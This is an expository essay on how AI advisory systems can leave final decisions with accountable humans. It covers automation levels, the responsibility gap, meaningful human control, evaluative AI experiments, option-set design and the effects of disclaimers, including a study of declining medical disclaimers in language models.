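# Keeping final decisions with accountable humans in AI advisory systems

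## Who advises, who decides and who answers for the decision

An AI advisory system is software that informs, compares or recommends, while a person makes the decision. A doctor reads a program's suggested diagnosis and then chooses a treatment. A judge looks at a risk score before ruling on bail. Someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city and then decides. Such software is much older than the current language models. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace decision support back to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees. They describe its present job as generating, evaluating and ranking courses of action for a human decider. They discuss it separately from autonomous weapons because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. The same caution applies to theories of human control, many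 of which grew out of the debate on weapons that pick and attack targets unaided. With an advisory system, a person is nominally in charge the whole time, and the difficulty is to say when that person has real control over the decision.

### Three roles, two arrangements

The adviser supplies information or a recommendation. The decider is the person with authority to accept, change or reject it. The accountable person is someone whom others can ask for reasons, correct, and hold responsible for the consequences. One person often fills two of these roles, which makes it easy to miss that the roles can be separate.

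Suppose a school buys software that matches its final-year students with university courses. A student enters her predicted grades and interests, the program ranks pharmacy first, and she applies. Every pharmacy department rejects her because she never took chemistry, a requirement the ranking left out. Her parents see the careers teacher, who picked the software and told the students to rely on it. He can explain himself, apologise, or stop using the software. The program advised, the student decided, and the teacher answers for the guidance, although he neither ranked the courses nor chose one. The student has to live with the result of her choice, but she doesn't have to justify it to anyone.

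If she had taken chemistry, her application would have gone to a different kind of decider, an admissions tutor, perhaps with a ranking program of his own. He is a qualified authority, meaning someone whom a law, profession or community recognises as entitled to decide a certain kind of question. Doctors, judges and teachers are also qualified authorities. So is a mufti, a scholar who answers questions on points of Islamic law by giving fatwas. The mufti is a mixed case, because he settles what the answer is but the questioner generally still has to decide what to do about it.

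Letting a user decide about her own life can go wrong in different ways from letting an authority decide about someone else's. The student knows her own wishes better than anyone, but she may well be unable to spot a bad recommendation, and nobody checks it for her. Any protection has to be in place when she reads the advice. It may come from the option set, meaning the alternatives the system shows, their order and any default, or from a disclaimer, which states what the system is not, cannot do or should not be relied on for. The system may also decline a question it could have attempted (abstention) or send her to a named kind of qualified person (referral).

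The admissions tutor has the training but no stake in the outcome, since the consequences fall on an applicant who probably never sees the program's ranking. He may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. A disclaimer on his screen does little for the applicant, who needs some way to appeal and a meaningful review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Safeguards do not transfer easily between decisions made for others and decisions people make for themselves. Appealing one's own choice makes no sense, and requiring a second signature on an adult's decision about her own life would be paternalistic.

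### Where advice ends

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, use a ten-level scale to describe how people and machines share decisions, developed from an earlier list by Sheridan and Verplank.

| Level | What the computer does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person |
| 2 | Lays out all the alternatives | The person |
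| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The person, among what remains |
| 4 | Recommends one | The person |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The person, by approving |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | The computer, unless the person objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The computer |
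| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The computer |
| 10 | Acts on everything and disregards the person | The computer |

Levels 2 to 4 are purely advisory. At level 5 the person still decides, though approving may take one click while refusing means working out an alternative. The main change comes at level 6, where the system acts unless someone objects, even if nobody has thought about the decision. The advisory levels also differ greatly from one another. At level 3 the software removes alternatives before the decider sees them, so a course finder that shows five courses out of thousands has already done most of the choosing.

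Parasuraman and colleagues apply levels of automation separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A hospital program might gather and analyse all the information itself and leave only the choice of action to a doctor. Calling the whole program "advisory" would be misleading, because the word fits only its role in that choice.

The scale probably describes a system's design better than it describes people's behavior. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, share his doubt that such models capture how operators behave in complex systems. For example, a student who simply takes the first option on a level 2 list is treating it as a level 4 recommendation, even though the software is the same.

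Policy writing tends to use coarser terms for human oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, take three from the European Union's 2019 guidelines. A human *in the loop* takes part in each decision, like a researcher who confirms each patient a program has picked for a clinical trial. A human *on the loop* watches a system that runs by itself and steps in when needed; their example is a program that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on the ones it cannot handle. A human *in command* keeps ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. Their example of command, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a program's safety predictions, looks very much like being in the loop. The term is more useful when it refers to control over whether and how an organisation uses a system. A hospital board that can withdraw a diagnostic program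 is in command of it even if no member ever sees a scan. An advisory system needs somebody in the loop, even when somebody is also in command.

### Why leave the decision with a person

Some of the usual reasons for keeping final decisions with humans, though not all, depend on humans being more accurate than the software. Those reasons weaken as the software improves.

Reaching a good decision does not give a system the authority to make it. A judge's sentence binds a defendant because the judge holds a legal office, which a program that reaches the same sentence does not hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, make the related point that whether it is fair to blame an agent depends partly on the agent's position in a recognised structure of duties. Decisions about a person's own life belong to that person, so a better forecast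 of a student's happiness would not transfer her choice to whoever made the forecast.

A human's knowledge of the particular case is a less durable reason for leaving the final decision to them. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a program that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal scans, and they want a physician to weigh its findings against the patient's own report and a physical examination. That is sensible as long as the physician has evidence the program lacks. If the program is given the same evidence, the argument becomes weaker and will sometimes favor letting the program decide.

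Someone who contests a decision may raise a consideration that no designer anticipated, and a human decider can take it into account and change the outcome. This supports having a person available, though not necessarily at the first step, since an appeals officer could in principle reverse a machine's decision.

The last reason is that people want someone to blame or correct, and software cannot lose a licence or feel a reprimand. Human review has drawbacks (Kandikatla and Radeljić mention the delay in medical emergencies), but a society may accept them to have a named person answer for the decision. This assumes, however, that the person could have done otherwise, and much of the philosophical literature is about cases where they could not have.

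### The responsibility gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary machines. By supplying a manual that describes what a device will do, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator. She is responsible if she burns her house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. In both cases, whoever has control is responsible, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

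The usual way of assigning responsibility fails when machines learn during operation. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own parameters since installation, and the building's operator gave no wrong command. Blaming either would be unjust because neither had enough control. Matthias also thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

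Matthias rejects the idea that an advisory system closes the responsibility gap by leaving the final decision to a human. In a footnote on a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, he argues that the program exists for places with no expert to check it, and that nobody would need it where an expert was available. This goes too far, because a hospital with plenty of pathologists may still want a second reading. His remark that human supervision fails when the machine has an informational advantage over its operator is harder to answer. People consult an adviser because it has, or seems to have, knowledge they lack, so they may be less able to judge the decisions they must answer for when the advice is more useful.

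In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias argued that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can delegate a great deal and remain responsible if two conditions are met. They build on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin her mechanism and cannot blame it afterwards. A student who always takes the top-ranked course is in a similar position, but she does not understand the ranking as well as the coin-tosser understands coins, and that difference seems to matter.

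The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts. An image classifier that successfully separated wolves from huskies still failed this condition, because it was detecting snow in the background. A course recommender could fail in the same way if it ranked courses by what students with similar grades chose rather than by what would suit the particular student.

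The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. They all act in good faith, but none of them satisfies the condition because none has both kinds of understanding. The same problem could arise between a software firm and a careers teacher who uses its system.

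On this account, a person's presence in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is also present. A person can also have meaningful control and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon has it under meaningful control, and is culpable for that reason. The account gives less guidance on whose reasons a system should track and how closely, leaving both to the context, so two people could accept all of it and still disagree about a given hospital program.

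### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody would answer for a decision, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she also points to the designers who left out the direct indicator and the managers who tolerated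 a faulty filter system for weeks. She thinks the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 could be blamed in the same way. She chose these famous accidents as cautionary tales, so they show that the pattern exists but are little evidence of how common it is. The parallel with advisory systems is still close, because a doctor who approves a recommendation based on the program's own summary is also relying on indirect evidence that may be misleading.

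### What makes a decider accountable in fact

Four conditions distinguish a decider who can fairly answer for a decision from one who merely takes the blame. None of these writers lists all four together, but each condition has support in their arguments.

The person making the decision needs information about the case beyond the system's output, so that she can check the output against it. She also needs competence in both the subject and the tool's weak points. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think military commanders will often lack this competence, even when the rules clearly assign them the responsibility.

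A reviewer needs the power to refuse a recommendation. Kandikatla and Radeljić ask that reviewers have the independence to challenge an output instead of deferring to it. A formal right of override (a decision that departs from the recommendation) may not give them that independence. If every override requires an hour of paperwork and a talk with his head of department, an admissions tutor will not make many. Whether reviewers with all these advantages catch errors is an empirical question, and their legal obligations vary.

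Finally, the person who decides has a duty to give reasons. According to Matthias, when we call a person responsible, we mean partly that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. A tutor who says only "The program ranked her 212th" has explained nothing about the applicant. If he knows that he will have to say more, he has a motive to look at her file before he decides.

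People who decide for others have a duty to give reasons. The student choosing her own course still needs information, some competence and the freedom to ignore the software's ranking, but she doesn't have to justify her choice to anyone. Instead, the careers teacher and the firm that sold him the software must explain the advice they gave her.

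## Recommendations, lists of options and evidence for and against

A person can have full authority over a decision and still do little of the deciding. How much they do depends a lot on the form of the system's advice. The system can recommend one answer, list several options with their trade-offs, or wait for the user to propose an answer and then give evidence for and against it.

### The same decision with each form of advice

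For example, an 82-year-old widower who has fallen twice at home in one winter might be deciding where to live. The decision is his, and he consults a housing program that has his medical summary, his finances and the floor plan of his house.

If the program gives a single recommendation, he reads that he should move to a particular care home because he lives alone, has already fallen twice and would have staff nearby at night. These reasons are all true, but they all favor moving, so he could easily miss that two other arrangements scored almost as well, or that the home doesn't take dogs. He can accept or refuse, but if he refuses, he has learned nothing about what to do instead.

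A list of options for a man who has had a serious fall might show a care home, daily visits from a carer and his daughter's spare room, with the monthly cost of each, the estimated risk of another serious fall and the distance from his friends. He then has to work out how much extra risk he would accept to stay close to them. He will probably notice any trade-off that has its own column, but he is much less likely to think of an option missing from the table, such as moving his bed downstairs.

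In the last version, the program asks what he is considering, and he types that he would like to stay where he is and sleep on the ground floor. The evidence in favor is that both falls happened on the stairs and that there is a bathroom downstairs. The evidence against is that both happened at night, when nobody would hear him. He might add an alarm pendant to his plan and ask again. He controls which options the program examines, but he may never hear of options he didn't think of, and he may stop at the first one that sounds all right. He also has to trust the evidence, much as he would have had to trust the recommendation.

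On the ten-level scale that Parasuraman and colleagues use, a recommendation is at level 4 and a short list of options is at level 3. Presenting evidence for and against has no obvious place on the scale, because at levels 3 and 4 the computer supplies the alternatives.

### Miller's case for evaluative AI

Miller (2023) calls the last approach evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. He introduces it with two imaginary friends, both with a record of excellent judgement. Bluster always gives an answer, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you propose to do and gives you evidence for and against it, for as many proposals as you like, without recommending any. When Miller described the two at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence, since they were choosing between descriptions and had no decision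 to make.

Miller criticises the usual design in explainable AI, where a program recommends something and then explains why, so that people can tell when to trust it. He thinks such explanations mostly address the wrong question. A doctor using a diagnostic program has to judge both what is wrong with the patient and whether the program's output is sound. An explanation of the output helps the doctor judge the program but may do little to help diagnose the patient, particularly if the doctor suspects a different disease. Even an explanation of why the answer is A rather than B is a defence of A. It doesn't give the best case for B or compare B with C.

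Miller also worries about fixation, where people settle on one hypothesis and look only for support. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller therefore wants experts to use intuition to pick out likely options, and software to help them test those options.

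His example is a prototype program for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible conditions. The doctor opens one of them, basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The program doesn't recommend a diagnosis, but it does narrow the options, so a doctor who trusts the highlighting could miss a condition outside the three.

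Miller limits his proposal to fairly important, infrequent decisions, where an accountable person has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that his framework doesn't help anyone work out what matters to those affected. That is a large gap for the widower, whose choice depends on how he weighs safety against independence.

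### Experiments on evidence without a recommendation

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favorable test, in which 302 people used six features, such as age and location, to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The software scored each feature by its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the feature is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If 60% of cheap houses were badly built and 20% of the others were, bad construction would be three times as likely in a cheap house. The logarithm of 3 is positive, so bad construction would count as evidence for a low price.

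Each participant judged 12 houses, and the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted price and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| The evidence about the predicted price, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
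| The evidence about all three prices, with no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

The Brier score measures the squared gap between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. People scored best when they saw evidence about every option, and they took no longer than when they saw the recommendation.

The result depends a good deal on how often the model is wrong. Evidence about all three prices cut agreement with bad predictions by about 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with good ones by about 7. If those rates stayed fixed, the recommendation would lead to fewer of these two kinds of error in total once the model was right more than about 75% of the time. The rates would probably shift as people learned how good the model was, but a result from a model that fails half the time still shouldn't be applied to a much better one.

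Evidence can mislead people too. Le and colleagues had a separate group of 95 people explain their choices. For one expensive house, all the evidence about "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw the evidence about all three prices wrongly chose medium.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 personal details such as age and education. The evaluative version of the AI had buttons that revealed evidence for and against. Its users had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no AI and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation, although the differences among the groups were not statistically significant. Users of the evaluative version took about 52 seconds per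 estimate, roughly 10 more than the recommendation group.

One explanation is that people didn't look at the evidence. Only 62.6% of the evaluative group opened both sides every time. But this can't fully explain the result, because another group saw all the evidence automatically and showed no significant improvement either. The model was also not much better than the participants, so they had little to gain from using it. When people later described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the personal details on average, while the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suspects that the evaluative group had relied on the software to do some of their thinking, which the design was supposed to prevent.

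Accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, or at least not the only thing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI advice was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who received recommendations, people who explored evidence without one and people who worked alone. What did change was the criterion, meaning how much evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. It is calculated as

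c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Zero is neutral. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones has a criterion of about 0.5, which is on the cautious side.

A bare recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with working alone, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When a recommendation came with tools for exploring other interpretations, the criterion still fell by 0.21. With the tools but no recommendation, the difference from working alone was small and not significant.

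Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, and in their motivating example of a forensic analyst it would be serious, because a lower threshold means more false accusations. It is less clearly a fault in the experiment, where people who worked alone were very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people toward neutral. The claim that experts are equally susceptible should also be read cautiously, because the participants were members of the public with differing knowledge of such puzzles.

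These tasks had fixed answers, so none of them tested the part of evaluative AI that matters most to the widower, which is responding to an idea the user brings. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025) came closer with an investment task. It compared an assistant that recommended changes with one that responded to the user's own reasoning. The second led to slightly better outcomes and fitted people's thinking better, but the first took less effort to use and gave them more new ideas. This is roughly what one would expect from the widower's case, since a program that only examines his proposals may never mention the option he needs.

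### Measuring how far advice moves someone

Weight of advice is a common way to put a number on a person's response to advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the widower puts his chance of managing another year at home at 60%. The program estimates 80%, and he settles on 75%. He has moved 15 of the 20 points between his estimate and the program's, so the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A value of 0 means he ignored the advice, 1 means he adopted it fully, and a negative value means he moved away from it.

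The formula doesn't take the truth into account. If his real chance was 78%, the advice helped him, but if it was 55%, following the advice was a mistake, and the score is 0.75 either way. Averages can also mislead. A group scores 0.5 if half the people ignore the advice and half copy it, or if everyone splits the difference, but only in the second case are people weighing the advice against their own estimates. When the advice matches the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, even though the agreement may have made the person far more confident.

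The measure also needs a single number for people to move toward, which a list of options or a page of evidence doesn't provide. It wouldn't detect the change in people's standard of evidence that Benk and Miller found, either.

### Answering or waiting before the advice appears

Asking people for an initial estimate may itself change how they use advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such requests as one of several forms of cognitive forcing, interventions that interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision. Medicine already uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

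The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestions and explanations immediately. With cognitive forcing, people either had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice and could then revise it, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

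Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to how often people got the whole swap right (33% with forcing and 35% when the advice appeared immediately). But when the AI chose the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced how often people went along with it, from 64% with immediate advice to 48%. The three forcing designs performed about equally well.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a short questionnaire on Need for Cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, could easily have been chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient, so the gap was mainly in the harder task of getting the whole swap right. Forced pauses may therefore most help people who are already inclined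 to think the matter through.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, rating them 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were less willing to use them often, though these differences were not significant. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by user satisfaction could choose the one that misleads people most.

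### How an option set can settle the matter

Whoever builds a list of options decides which options to include, how to order and word them, and what happens if the user does nothing.

In the meal experiment, most of the people who would have found the right answer alone missed it when the AI's list left it out. Buçinca and colleagues produced the AI's errors by omitting the main source of carbohydrates from its list of recognised ingredients. Participants could still see that ingredient in the photograph and select it from a menu. Without any AI, they picked it 49% of the time. With the AI's list and explanations, they picked it 8% of the time, and cognitive forcing raised this only to 27%. The omission was not the only influence, because the program also suggested replacing something else.

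The widower's missing downstairs bedroom is harder to notice than that, because he has no photograph showing what the table leaves out. A missing criterion can matter as much as a missing option. If the table compares cost and risk but not whether he can keep his dog, he will probably give the dog less weight than he would want to.

There is better evidence on when to show advice than on how to order a list of options. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions if they saw the recommendation only after deciding for themselves. Le and colleagues cite another study that found no significant difference in accuracy between seeing advice before and after answering, although people who answered first were more likely to revise. The meal program always ranked its suggested replacements from best to worst, so its results can't separate the effect of an item's position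 from the effect of its quality. Miller expects that showing probabilities would make people fixate on the most likely option, much as a recommendation does. If he is right, a ranked list is close to a recommendation of its first option.

Defaults take effect when people do nothing. In Kornowicz's experiment, the evidence stayed hidden unless people clicked, and more than a third of the group left some of it unopened. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering study in which people clicked on at least one of the AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own fact-checking experiment with 208 people, the evidence appeared in the same window as the AI's verdict, and participants overwhelmingly named it as the most useful source of information. These defaults affect what people see. If the housing program had already ticked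 an option, the same inertia would presumably favor that option, and it would do more damage because the widower could end up with a care home by changing nothing.

The wording of options can direct people's attention before they weigh them. When Warren and colleagues piloted their task, they asked people whether a claim was true or false, and people read the evidence and largely ignored the AI. To get people to engage with the AI, the researchers changed the choices to "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". They had watched only a few people and did not measure the change's effect separately, but it shows how easily a designer can change what a decision is about by renaming the buttons. They also cite work in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers. A housing program that labels one option "safe" and another "independent" is already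 influencing the choice, even if every figure in the table is accurate.

### Better lists, and questions before answers

The simplest fix is to tell users how the program chose its options. The widower's table could include a note that it covers arrangements within ten miles that he can afford and doesn't consider alterations to his house, so he knows where to look for what is missing. A list of religious opinions would likewise need to name the schools of Islamic law it draws on. The criteria have to be specific, since a description like "the best options for you" doesn't tell users what was left out.

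A "none of these" choice lets him reject the whole list instead of picking the least bad item. It is useful only if it gives him a next step, such as a box where he can propose his own arrangement or the name of a housing adviser. If it just closes the program, he is in the same position as someone who refuses a single recommendation.

Asking for priorities first changes what goes on the list. If the widower says at the start that he won't give up the dog, the program can drop the care homes that refuse pets and add a column for the others. Quan and Chin (2026) tested something close to this in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, which reports two experiments with 54 people each. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time and took notes. An assistant summarised the notes on request, then asked what their priorities were or what they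 still needed to know. People chose more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would help. The samples are small, and the summaries may have helped as much as the questions did.

Other designs rely almost entirely on questions. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) describes a chatbot that helps students and junior researchers choose a research direction by asking about their interests. Tutoring programs use the same kind of shared control for learning tasks. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes another conversational system, which asks about the user's gut feelings about a decision, relevant experiences of their own or of people they know, and outside constraints. Such questions have some influence on the user. If the program asks the widower about his fear of falling before it asks about his friends, he may give safety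 more weight than he otherwise would. He should be able to change his stated priorities after seeing the options, because people often find out what they care about by seeing what they would have to give up for it.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about these mixtures. It treats an interface as a collection of reasoning cues, separate pieces of AI information that can each influence a decision, such as a recommended plan, an unusual feature of the case or a note on what other clinicians did. The researchers designed eight types of cue for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and studied them with six intensive-care teams and 25 physicians. Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in a case, while others led them to consider alternatives or to prefer a particular plan. Physicians valued cues that fitted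 their current goals and added to what they already knew. The study examined physicians' reasoning, not patient outcomes, but it suggests asking how each item on the screen affects the decision-maker's thinking instead of classifying the whole system as one that recommends or one that doesn't.

### When people want an answer

Many people don't want a list of options. They came to the software because they were tired, frightened or short of time, and a table of trade-offs leaves them with the same decision and more details to consider. Quan and Chin cite research on choice overload in which larger assortments can leave people less engaged and less satisfied.

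Professionals also complain about lists of options. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians received a recommended treatment, a set of options to consider or a set of options to avoid. Many of those told what to avoid, 23 in all, wrote that they would rather see what to do. Five physicians with options to consider described confusion or discomfort when the alternatives diverged, and one complained about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence", though conflicting options may accurately reflect conflicting evidence. The comments also give some evidence against the idea that a recommendation stops people thinking. Of the seven physicians who wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, five had received a single recommended treatment. These numbers are small and come from free-text comments,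 which record how physicians felt rather than how well they treated patients.

Designers can improve an AI's recommendations rather than remove them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports on explanations that compare the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given. These improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy. This weakens Miller's case somewhat, because the problem may be partly due to explanations that ignore what the user already thinks.

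The extra effort is also easier to justify for some decisions than for others. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations, but argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high, someone is accountable and there is time. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people and AI together rarely outperform the better of the two alone, and adds that users differ in how much detail and control they want. In the word-puzzle experiment, working through the evidence took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than a bare recommendation. That delay matters little to someone choosing where to live, but it adds up to hours for someone who has to clear hundreds of cases in a shift, and in an emergency even one such delay could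 be too long.

For rare and personal decisions like the widower's, a reasonable compromise is for the program to ask for his priorities, show him the options and the criteria used to select them, and give a recommendation only if he presses a button. This kind of button was one of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment, and it did about as well as the other two. It lets him get an answer after he has seen the alternatives. But the design will achieve very little if most people press the button as soon as the page loads, so the firm that runs the program should count how often that happens.

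## Disclaimers and statements of limited authority

A woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for her back. Whether the reply is a single answer or a list of painkillers, it may come with a disclaimer. Disclaimers differ a lot in what they require her to do, and some don't require any action.

| What the disclaimer states | How it might read | What she would have to do |
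|---|---|---|
| The answer may be wrong | "This answer may contain mistakes." | Check it somewhere else |
| The system is not a licensed professional | "I am an AI, not a pharmacist." | Put the question to a pharmacist |
| The answer is not an official ruling | "This is not a decision on your prescription." | Get the decision from whoever has the authority to make it |
| The system covers only certain sources or topics | "This program checks prescription medicines only." | Look elsewhere for medicines sold without a prescription |
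| A named person decides | "Mrs Hale, your practice pharmacist, decides on changes to your prescription." | Speak to Mrs Hale before changing her tablets |

Every source she could consult, including her doctor, can make mistakes, so the warning gives her no particular reason to doubt this answer. She also has to work out for herself how to check the answer.

A disclaimer that an AI system holds no professional licence concerns its status rather than its accuracy. It would be true even of a program that knew more about drug interactions than any pharmacist. Users learn from it that no one who could lose a licence over the answer is responsible for it. A notice that an answer is not an official ruling serves the same purpose for questions that an office-holder has to settle, as with the "not a fatwa" notices on some religious chatbots.

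A statement of scope helps Mrs Hale most in judging the answer, because it shows where the program is likely to fail. If the program checks only prescription medicines, the lack of a warning about ibuprofen is not evidence that ibuprofen is safe. Naming the person who decides is the most direct way to keep a decision with a person, but if Mrs Hale doesn't know she has this job or doesn't have time for it, the notice just gives the patient someone to blame.

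### Where the disclaimer appears

The woman accepted the chatbot's terms of service once, perhaps years ago and probably without reading them. A warning there might matter in a lawsuit, but it can't affect how she reads today's answer. A permanent banner is visible while she reads, but it is the same whether she asks about medicines or a soup recipe. A disclaimer inside the answer can be specific to ibuprofen and blood pressure, and it stays attached if she forwards the answer to her sister.

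A warning at the moment of action appears just before someone pays, prescribes or submits a form. It has the best chance of affecting the decision, for much the same reason as the forced pauses in the meal experiment, but the person has to be using the software at that moment. A pharmacy's website could warn her when she puts ibuprofen in her basket, but a chatbot can't detect that she is about to take it at home.

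Repetition weakens most of these notices through habituation, because people respond less and less to a signal when nothing follows from it. A user who has seen the same banner above 200 harmless answers has learned to skip it by the time she reaches a harmful one. Skipping it is partly rational, since a notice that appears equally often on good and bad answers gives her no evidence about which kind she is reading. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) examined whether, across ten fictional eye emergencies, the cases that produced potentially harmful answers more often also produced disclaimers more often. It found almost no linear relationship for DeepSeek R1.

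There is little direct evidence on how a disclaimer's placement affects readers. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI, with no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. On a five-point scale, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 for the small one, 3.40 for the bold one and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not statistically significant. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, which suggests that the question wasn't measuring much. Todkar also reports signs of "banner blindness" for the AI passages, but the evidence is a rating of 3.11 with the banner compared with 3.12 with no disclaimer.

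A survey that takes under ten minutes can't show how people react to a disclaimer after seeing it repeatedly for months. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021) called for studies that follow users over time to see how their reactions to warnings change. Without such studies, the claim that people become habituated to AI disclaimers rests mostly on research into other kinds of warning.

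### The fall in medical disclaimers

Users may be seeing fewer disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, drawn from common internet searches, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They also gave image-reading models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Every model received every item three times in early 2025. They then searched the outputs for statements such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice", but did not count advice to see a doctor.

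The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers to the written questions. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. For images, the reported average fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

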